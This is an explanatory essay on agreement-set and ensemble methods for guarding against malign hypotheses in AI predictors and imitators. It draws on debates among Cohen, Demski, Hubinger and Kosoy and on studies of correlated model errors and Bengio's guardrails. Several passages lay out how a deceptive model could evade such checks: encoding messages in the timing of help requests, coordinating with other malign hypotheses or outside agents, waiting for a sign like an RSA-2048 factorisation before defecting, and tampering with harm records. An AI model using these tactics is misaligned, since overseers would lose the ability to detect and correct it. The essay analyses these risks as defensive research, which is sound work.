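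Demski sees a risk in the request simply because it is an output channel, which he assumes a sufficiently intelligent malign agent could exploit. Cohen accepted this attitude as a reason to do more research but not as a factual claim, because it treats a 20-bit channel and an unlimited one as equally dangerous. He thinks the 20-bit channel is probably safe and the unlimited one probably isn't.

Cohen and Demski assume different things about how a small channel does harm. Cohen's example requires a person to read the message and act on it, and 20 bits are less than three characters of ordinary text. In Demski's chain of events, only the timing of the request matters, so nobody has to read a message. The 20 bits then measure how many moments the malign hypothesis could choose from.

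To take invented numbers, if a request at a random moment had a one in ten million chance of setting off a disaster, a malign hypothesis that could foresee every consequence and choose among 2^20 moments would have about a 10 percent chance of finding a disastrous one. In general, this choice can multiply the risk by at most 2^20, or about a million, so twenty bits are harmless if the risk at a random moment is far below one in a million. Cohen evidently believes the risk is that low, since he doubted that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction through such chains of events. Neither he nor Demski estimated the risk or considered how far ahead a hypothesis could foresee a disaster.

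#### More than one request

A malign hypothesis can force more than one help request if the demonstrator acts at random. Cohen and colleagues' rule doesn't discard a hypothesis after one mistake. Its threshold is low enough to keep an honest hypothesis that has had bad luck, so it can also keep a malign one that has made errors.

For example, suppose the true hypothesis and a malign one start with equal weight, and α is one in a billion. If the malign hypothesis keeps predicting approval of suspicious transfers, each refusal by the clerk divides its odds by 99, so it drops out of the set after five refusals. A hypothesis that deviates less lasts longer. For the earlier one that gives approval 0.3 instead of 0.6, each answer divides its odds by about 1.2 on average, so it can cause around 108 requests before it drops out. But it can't determine exactly when they occur, because at each such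 invoice the imitator is more likely to act than to ask.

Several malign hypotheses could also combine their requests into a longer message. If 50 of them each force one request at a chosen step among the first 2^20, the pattern can carry about 786 bits, or 98 characters. Cohen answered that any malign hypothesis that opposed the message could disrupt it. But it could do so only by adding requests, since no prediction it makes can cancel a disagreement between two others. The disrupter would therefore have to sacrifice some of its own weight, as in a plan to exhaust the demonstrator. The senders could also repeat parts of the message so that a few extra requests wouldn't garble it. If the malign hypotheses are all versions of one program, none of them would have a reason to disrupt the message.

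Cohen also suggested that the predictor could ask for help at random, with a one-in-a-million chance at each step. Over 2^20 steps, this adds about one request on average, so a reader would usually have only one or two requests to choose between, and the message would lose roughly one of its 20 bits. Removing ten bits would take about a thousand random requests, or one every thousand steps. Random requests also don't prevent harm that doesn't depend on anyone reading the message, because the malign request still happens at the chosen moment.

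Cohen thought that if help requests were the only remaining means of attack, people should recognise that as a lot of progress. Control over 20 bits, or even 786, is much less than control over a whole answer. Demski still called control through help requests his main worry, ahead of the extra computation, and Cohen said this worry made much more sense to him.

### Predictions that make themselves true

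Malign hypotheses may also gain influence without any disagreement. For example, a predictor might publish each morning the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank that day. If the published number is below 0.5, customers stay calm and the probability of a bank run is 0.05. If the published number is 0.5 or higher, they panic and the probability of a run is 0.95.

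| Published probability | Actual probability of a run | Accurate once published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |

The true hypothesis describes how customers react, so it gives a bank run a probability of 0.05 if the predictor publishes 0.05, and 0.95 if the predictor publishes 0.95. An agreement rule could compute what every member predicts if the predictor publishes a given number, and allow that number only if all the predictions match it. The true hypothesis's predictions would rule out 0.30 and 0.70 but allow both 0.05 and 0.95. A malign hypothesis whose agents want the bank to fail can make the same predictions, so 0.95 can pass the check without anyone lying or coordinating.

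The choice between the two numbers then has to depend on something other than accuracy. If the predictor tests candidates in an order set by its heaviest hypothesis, and that hypothesis is malign, it will publish 0.95. A run will probably follow. Both hypotheses gave the run a probability of 0.95, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, and the malign one can do the same the next morning. Over 100 days, the bank would suffer about 95 runs instead of five. Cohen's argument that a malign hypothesis can act only once doesn't apply here, because it concerns false predictions and this hypothesis would never make one.

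A predictor that averages fixed forecasts can even give the harmful hypothesis more weight. Suppose a benign hypothesis gives a run a probability of 0.05, because runs used to be rare, and a malign one gives it 0.95. If the malign one has slightly more than half the weight, the average is above one half and the customers panic. When the run happens, the malign hypothesis's odds improve by a factor of 19, and its share rises from about 50 percent to about 95 percent. Under an agreement rule, the benign hypothesis would have forced a help request. It would have protected the bank better than the true hypothesis does, because it is wrong about how customers respond.

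An imitator is safer in this respect because its hypotheses predict what a person would publish rather than what will come true. If the demonstrator is an economist who would never publish 0.95 while 0.05 was available, the true hypothesis gives publishing 0.95 a probability of zero and blocks it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presents a similar guarantee for language models that may abstain. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of producing one is at most some multiple of the probability under the safer of two models. If 0.95 counts as unsafe, this guarantee can keep it rare only if one of the models seldom produces it, and a model can be accurate without meeting that condition.

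### Agents outside the predictor

Someone in the outside world could exploit a predictor in a similar way. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of Dr Nefarious in a comment under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Dr Nefarious knows that people are using a model to predict what he will do, and he chooses his behaviour to influence them through the prediction. To be useful, the model's answer must depend on what he will really do, which gives him some control over it. Wentworth saw no way to avoid this except not asking, which may be impossible for someone who needs the answer to make good decisions. An honest hypothesis doesn't help, because Dr Nefarious controls what the correct answer is.

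In his second example, a malign hypothesis makes a deal with an agent in the world. They can't talk, so each simulates the other. The agent produces a very specific string of bits, and the hypothesis gains weight by predicting it perfectly. In return, the hypothesis manipulates the predictor on the agent's behalf. This deal changes the data, unlike the conditional cooperation between malign hypotheses discussed earlier.

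In the clerk example, the imitator learns only from the clerk's choices, so the outside agent has to influence those. Suppose a fraudster bribes the clerk to decide borderline invoices in a secret pattern. A malign hypothesis predicts the pattern with near certainty, while a benign one gives approval and refusal equal probability. The imitator asks about roughly half of these invoices, and each answer doubles the malign hypothesis's odds against the benign one. After about 60 invoices, 30 answers have multiplied those odds by about a billion, enough to push a benign hypothesis of equal initial weight out of a set with a threshold of one in a billion.

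The deal can't do the same to the true hypothesis except by rare luck, because the true hypothesis's predictions account for the bribe. It does endanger benign hypotheses that are only approximately right.

Wentworth thought that in such cases the designers have specified the wrong thing, because their prior and objective don't treat self-fulfilling predictions or such deals as people would want. Even a perfect search for the best hypothesis would leave these cases in place, so he didn't count them as search failures. Demski replied that a problem can be both a specification fault and a problem of agents inside the predictor, and that someone has to solve the malign prior whatever it's called. Either way, a stricter accuracy check wouldn't help, because the harmful predictions are accurate.

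#### A demonstrator who changes

An imitator can also alter the person it learns from. In Holtman's thought experiment, the malign policies kill the demonstrator, and the agent then learns to imitate his inactivity. Holtman traced this to the way the mathematics represents the demonstrator. In the thread under michaelcohen's post, he explained that a policy can be fixed, in that it specifies a response to every possible history, while the agent still influences which history occurs. Killing the demonstrator fulfills the prediction that he will do nothing, just as announcing 0.95 brings about the panic. Holtman recommended causal models as a better way to study how an agent and a changing demonstrator affect each other.

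His scenario requires the true policy to be missing from the agreement set at the fatal step, but a milder version doesn't. A clerk whom the imitator rarely consults might lose interest and start approving whatever it shows him. The true hypothesis would predict this correctly, and the imitator could then approve bad invoices without any disagreement. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this clerk, because he behaves differently when the imitator does his work than when he does it himself.

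### Possible remedies

The operators of the bank predictor could tell it to publish the lowest accurate number. This works when everyone knows which outcome is worse and the predictor can find all the accurate numbers. With a forecast about a war or a new technology, people may not know which self-fulfilling prediction is harmful.

Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses such predictions about hypothetical worlds. If an uninformed public would cause a run with probability 0.10, then 0.10 is the only correct answer, and an honest hypothesis can again block 0.95. But if the public in fact reads every prediction, no observation ever tests the answers, so false hypotheses keep their weight and can go on forcing help requests. The operators could withhold predictions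 on some randomly chosen days and learn only from those days, but the public would then sometimes have no forecast. The published 0.10 would also overstate the risk that readers actually face, because publishing it reduces that risk to 0.05.

Rewarding accuracy more carefully doesn't settle the choice between 0.05 and 0.95 either. Under the logarithmic score, both have an expected penalty of about 0.29 bits. If the panic were more predictable, so that publishing 0.99 made its probability 0.99, the expected penalty for that prediction would be only 0.08 bits. A predictor trained purely for accuracy would then score better by causing the panic, even without any malign hypotheses. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when predictions affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally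 doesn't match what the forecaster expects to happen after making it. With two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a perfect match would leave both 0.05 and 0.95 acceptable.

Rubi Hudson has also studied forecasters who compete for a fixed total reward while advising someone on a decision. A forecaster who steers the decision towards a more predictable outcome also makes prediction easier for their rivals, and so gains nothing. Bayes' rule already has this property, because a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting better than the others. In the bank example, neither hypothesis gained weight from the run. But this competition removes only the incentive that comes from the score, and the agents in the malign hypothesis wanted the bank to fail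 for other reasons.

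## Agreement among trained neural networks

An agreement rule needs a list of weighted hypotheses, but training a neural network produces only a single network. Training starts with random values for the network's parameters. It then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the network's errors on some examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces them. Designers who want an agreement set have to build it some other way, usually as an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

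### One model at a time

In the thread under michaelcohen's post, Hubinger compared gradient descent to following the single heaviest hypothesis, because it moves from one network to a slightly better one and never compares a large population. He doubted that more computing power would change this, because developers would always get more from an efficient local search than from anything close to full Bayesian inference. He also thought getting from one best model to the top *N* that the rule requires would be very hard. Kosoy didn't accept the contrast between local search and Bayesian inference, and expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Hubinger agreed at some level but saw no reason to expect that the error bounds would therefore apply.

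Cohen argued in his exchange with Demski that checking for agreement should require little extra computation. Most of the computation goes into finding a good hypothesis, and a search that finds one has already considered many others, so the predictor only has to keep the next-best ones. Demski granted this for an idealised search. But deep learning is efficient because it represents one hypothesis at a time, so it has no next-best hypotheses to keep.

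The nearest substitute would be earlier versions of the same network, saved during training. Demski thought these would make a poor agreement set. Their agreement means little because they resemble each other, and the older ones make more mistakes, which would cause unnecessary help requests. Research on "lottery tickets" also suggests that the beginnings of a trained network's structure already exist in its random starting values, so if the final network is malign, the earlier versions may contain the beginnings of the same malign structure. He concluded that the designer needs separate training runs from different starting points, which multiplies the computation by *N* in both training and use.

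### How many runs it would take

Comparing 100 networks means a hundredfold slowdown. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls this slowdown the least of the rule's problems. He estimates that a high chance of safety would require a slowdown of about 10 times if a training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a safe system, and about 10,000 times if that chance is 0.01 percent.

These estimates are somewhat low, because ensembles of those sizes would contain only one benign network on average. If each run has a 10 percent chance of being benign, independently of the others, the probability that all ten runs are malign is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. It takes 44 runs to bring this probability below 1 percent. If the chance is 0.01 percent per run, the probability that all 10,000 runs are malign is 37 percent, and it takes about 46,000 runs to bring it below 1 percent.

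The larger problem is the assumption of independence. Suppose that with probability *c*, something about the training method makes every run malign, and that otherwise each run is benign with probability *q*, independently. The chance that all *N* runs are malign is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)^*N*

This never falls below *c*, however large *N* is. A single run has a 10 percent chance of being benign in every column of the table.

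| Runs | All malign if independent | All malign if *c* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2 | All malign if *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| 44 | 0.97% | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 50% | 90% |

Demski thinks most of the doubt is shared across runs, which is close to the case in the last column. He infers that the ensemble would have to be even larger. But if the common cause affects every run, a larger ensemble won't help, and the designer has to change the training method.

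One benign network may not be enough either, because it could drop out through bad luck, as Ted did. Demski takes this to mean that when the networks are trained to imitate a person, one of them has to do so exactly. He counts 10^100 candidates, so the rule would need 10^100 times the processing power of a human brain.

Even if all the networks are benign, small differences between them cause help requests. Suppose that on a routine invoice, the networks' probabilities for approval range from 0.85 to 0.95. The lowest probability for approval is 0.85 and the lowest for refusal is 0.05, which sum to 0.90. Under the rule of Cohen and colleagues, the predictor asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.10, even though every network predicts that he is likely to approve. A larger ensemble tends to have a wider range, so it asks more often.

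### Getting different models out of one training method

Kosoy suggested that a developer could obtain more than one model by starting from different random parameters or by using simulated annealing, which adds noise to the search and gradually reduces it. Either might produce something like the top *N* hypotheses. Hubinger replied that models from the same basic training process probably behave very similarly. He cited evidence that the results of training massive networks vary little from run to run, and less as the networks grow.

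Kosoy's other suggestions depend less on chance. One was to estimate confidence using a neural network Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Another was to train a second model to give the opposite answer for each prediction, then compare how long the two models take to train or how large their parameters become. On the eleventh invoice, for example, the developer would train a network to match the clerk's first ten decisions but decline the transfer. If that network is about as easy to train as the one that approves, the past decisions don't determine the answer and the system should ask.

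This could expose an ambiguity that a hundred ordinary runs would all resolve in the same way, because it searches specifically for a dissenting answer. It would take a lot of compute, since every important prediction needs its own training run. A large network can also fit almost any answer to a new question, so the comparison would need a well-chosen threshold to avoid constant requests.

Cohen doubted that training a network from 10^100 starting points would help much, and he didn't advocate it. He expected that any local search capable of reaching general intelligence would have to work in a space where diverse hypotheses lie close together. Demski inferred that a very large network might already contain an ensemble, and asked how to check its members for agreement. Cohen had no method. He said that, for anyone convinced that advanced AI will consist of neural networks, he had reduced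 the problem of malign models to extracting diverse models from a network. He connected this to inductive ambiguity identification in the 2016 MIRI agenda.

They also disagreed about how promising this is. Cohen thought ten hours of failed attempts would be little evidence about a problem of this size, and that people should look for practical solutions near the best theoretical one. Demski answered that people he knew had thought about the consensus algorithm for much longer than that before concluding it was fruitless.

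### Training one network to know when to ask

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to decide for itself when to ask. The network would practise in artificial environments that a computer draws at random from a simplicity prior. Each time, it could either give probabilities for the possible outcomes or ask. Asking earns 0, and answering earns

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value, over all outcomes, of (*p* + ε) ÷ (*q* + ε)

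Here *p* is the network's probability for an outcome and *q* is the true probability, which the developers know because they made the environment. The constants δ and ε are small and unrelated to those in Kosoy's margin rule. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfectly accurate answer scores 0.1. A network that gives 0.99 to an outcome with a true probability of 0.01 scores 1 − 0.9 × 50 = −44, which cancels the gain from 440 accurate answers. Kosoy said this exact formula was probably not quite right.

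Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward may not end up pursuing it, and that a single network does not guarantee that a true model must approve every action. Kosoy answered that the developers could check the network's results against the best possible score. If the network made almost no false predictions in *n* artificial environments, and the real world resembled another draw from the same prior, its chance of failure there would be on the order of 1/*n*. Kosoy admitted that the number of environments needed would be impractically large, though not exponentially large.

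A malign network could defeat this check by waiting for a sign that it has left training. Hubinger's example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number. The network could verify the factors at once by multiplying them, but testers who don't know the factors can't fake the sign. Kosoy replied that a network trained only on artificial worlds, with no access to ours, couldn't tell whether it was still in training. Hubinger thought any competitive system would need real data, such as text from the internet, from which it could learn the year and much else.

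Kosoy and Hubinger also disagreed about whether training would find such a cautious network. Kosoy argued that a malign model must contain the information that its false answer is false, so a search powerful enough to find that model should also be able to find one that uses the same information to abstain. Hubinger argued that the search may find only a simple structure that works out good strategies for some arbitrary goal. Almost any goal would work, because a deceptive model behaves well during training whatever its goal, whereas an honest model has to contain the intended goal, which may be complicated. Kosoy answered that the reward for cautious prediction isn't complicated. Hubinger eventually accepted that the difficulty lay in Kosoy's assumption that the real world is a typical draw from the training prior, which is a strong form of realizability. He seriously questioned whether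 that assumption would hold in practice.

### Shared errors without shared goals

Networks can agree on a false answer without having goals. Suppose ten benign networks each get 10 percent of invoices wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would agree on the wrong answer for one invoice in 10 billion.

Now suppose that 5 percent of invoices have a misleading feature, such as a convincing forged letterhead, which fools each network with probability 0.95. Each network errs on about 5.5 percent of the remaining invoices, so its overall error rate is still 10 percent. All ten now err together on about 3 percent of invoices, which is 300 million times as often as if their errors were independent. The agreement rule passes these answers without a request, and testing the networks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

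#### Measurements on language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same errors. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

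| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5 percent of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 combinations, and found that the ways the models differed from human ratings were correlated too.

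Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was about 13.5 percentage points higher, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. Combining the best models from several companies may therefore give a designer less independence than they hoped for.

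Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

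Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer with probability 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.013, for a total of about 0.653. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0, and identical, fully confident models would score 1.

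Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues doubted that changing the architecture alone would restore diversity. They caution that they tested only multiple-choice questions, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to compare mistakes in free text. This limitation matters for an imitator that writes emails, which has many more ways to be wrong.

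*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined agreement across a whole ensemble rather than between pairs of models. It looked at the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23 percent of the models. The actual share varied widely between that figure and 100 percent. On some questions, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, which an agreement rule would have accepted.

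#### Asking compared with voting

The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

The benchmark paper concludes that reliability won't come from consensus. That follows for voting, but answering only when all 15 models agree, and asking for help otherwise, would have produced fewer false answers on the same data. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so this rule could have given a false answer on at most 1.6 percent. The best single model was wrong on 9.5 percent and the vote on 15.7 percent. However, the rule would have required help on at least 14.1 percent of the questions, where the vote was wrong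 although some model was right. It would also have required help whenever only one model was wrong.

Asking for help loses its benefit if the request goes to another model that makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found, after adjusting for accuracy, that all nine models they tested as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

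#### What exam errors can't reveal

These studies show that separately developed models give the same wrong answers, which is enough to weaken an agreement rule. None of the studies is about malign models, though, and the shared errors may come from training on similar text. Some of the overlap could also come from mistakes in the answer key, since the best models would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

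A malign model of the kind that Hubinger describes would do its best on test questions and give its false answer only later, so its test errors wouldn't reveal its plans. Two such models might share no test errors and still give the same false answer about a large transfer, or they might share all their test errors and have different goals. A designer therefore can't infer *c* from these figures. The figures also don't directly settle the dispute between Hubinger and Kosoy, because no one in these studies trained the same model many times from different starting points. But if models from rival companies share this many errors, repeated runs at one company would probably share at least as many.

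### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Michael Cohen (of the 2021 debate) and colleagues, applies the idea of an agreement set to warnings about harm. An AI agent proposes actions, and a separate guardrail blocks any that are too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well, one of them being correct. The member with the correct theory could be outvoted, but if the guardrail acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, it never underestimates the true risk.

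The members of a real committee wouldn't be equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues offer two ways to account for this. The simpler way multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm and uses the estimate of the theory with the largest product. They prove that with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided the true theory is in the prior and all observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The second condition excludes hypotheses that predict honestly for ten steps and falsely at the eleventh.

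The second way drops the condition and takes the highest estimate of harm from any theory in Cohen and colleagues' agreement set, with the same threshold α. As before, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, and while it does, this estimate can't fall below the true risk.

The difference matters if malign theories hold most of the weight. Suppose an action has a 90 percent chance of causing harm, and an honest theory gives that figure. Two malign theories, one with 60 percent of the weight and the other with nearly all the rest, both put the risk at 0.1 percent. The table shows the risk each method reports.

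| Weight of the honest theory | Weighted average | Largest product of weight and harm | Highest estimate in the set, α = 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |

If the guardrail blocks actions with a reported risk above 5 percent, using the average would allow this action in both cases. The product rule fails once the honest theory has a low enough weight. The last method depends only on whether the honest theory stays in the set, so agreement among the malign theories does not weaken it. A single malign theory can still block a harmless action by exaggerating its risk.

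#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each arm but doesn't know which features raise the payout. This leaves 1,024 (2^10) possible theories, all equally likely at first. Each game lasts up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

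The guardrail based on the agreement set rarely blocked an action when α was near 1, and the machine often exploded. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. For the theorem to guarantee 99 percent reliability here, α would have to be below about 10^−5, which is towards the low end of the range, where the guardrail stops the agent from doing much. No theory in the experiment was malign, so the results show how caution reduces reward but don't test how well it protects against an adversary.

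The guardrail also has to learn from records what counts as harm, and those records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set. The guardrail can then use the first theory to flag tampering with the records, provided that the theory counts tampering as harm. After successful tampering, though, the second theory fits the data better.

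#### Back to a trained network

Nobody can compute these posteriors exactly for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, and note that the agreement set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. They list the network's errors among the open problems and ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. A theorem about all the theories in a set does not cover a network that has failed to find the one honest theory, so the question of how to extract diverse models remains open.

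Later work in the Scientist AI programme, which aims for powerful AI that predicts without pursuing goals, keeps prediction separate from action. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a trained Predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior probability that a statement is true in a given context. It can answer directly or average over possible explanations that a component called the Explainer proposes. A deployment layer then releases the answer, withholds it or first checks it against a guardrail. The safety argument depends on the Predictor being honest, which here means that its answers are close to the true posterior.

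The training signal doesn't depend on what happens after people act on a prediction, so training doesn't reward the Predictor for steering events. This addresses one way a network could acquire goals, but doesn't by itself remove malign hypotheses from the posterior. A Predictor could be honest, in the sense that it faithfully reports its posterior average, and still be dangerous if malign hypotheses dominated that average.

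*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities for harm instead of a single number, and having it act on the top of the range. This would restore some of the caution of the 2024 proposal. With a limit of 5 percent, a single estimate of 3 percent would let an action through, but a range of 1 to 30 percent would lead the system to abstain or defer to someone else. The range protects against a joint false answer only if it includes the honest estimate.

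In the same work, the Predictor handles self-fulfilling predictions by treating a published forecast as an outside intervention, which leaves it with one correct posterior. In the bank example, the deployment layer then chooses whether to publish 0.05 or 0.95. Under the programme, such choices should follow written criteria that outsiders can audit.

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with other controls that are "heterogeneous and partially independent". For instance, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would first estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and other checks would then supplement its verdict. These checks add less if they fail in the same cases as the Predictor. If they are language models too, the measurements of Kim and colleagues suggest that they will often fail in the same cases.
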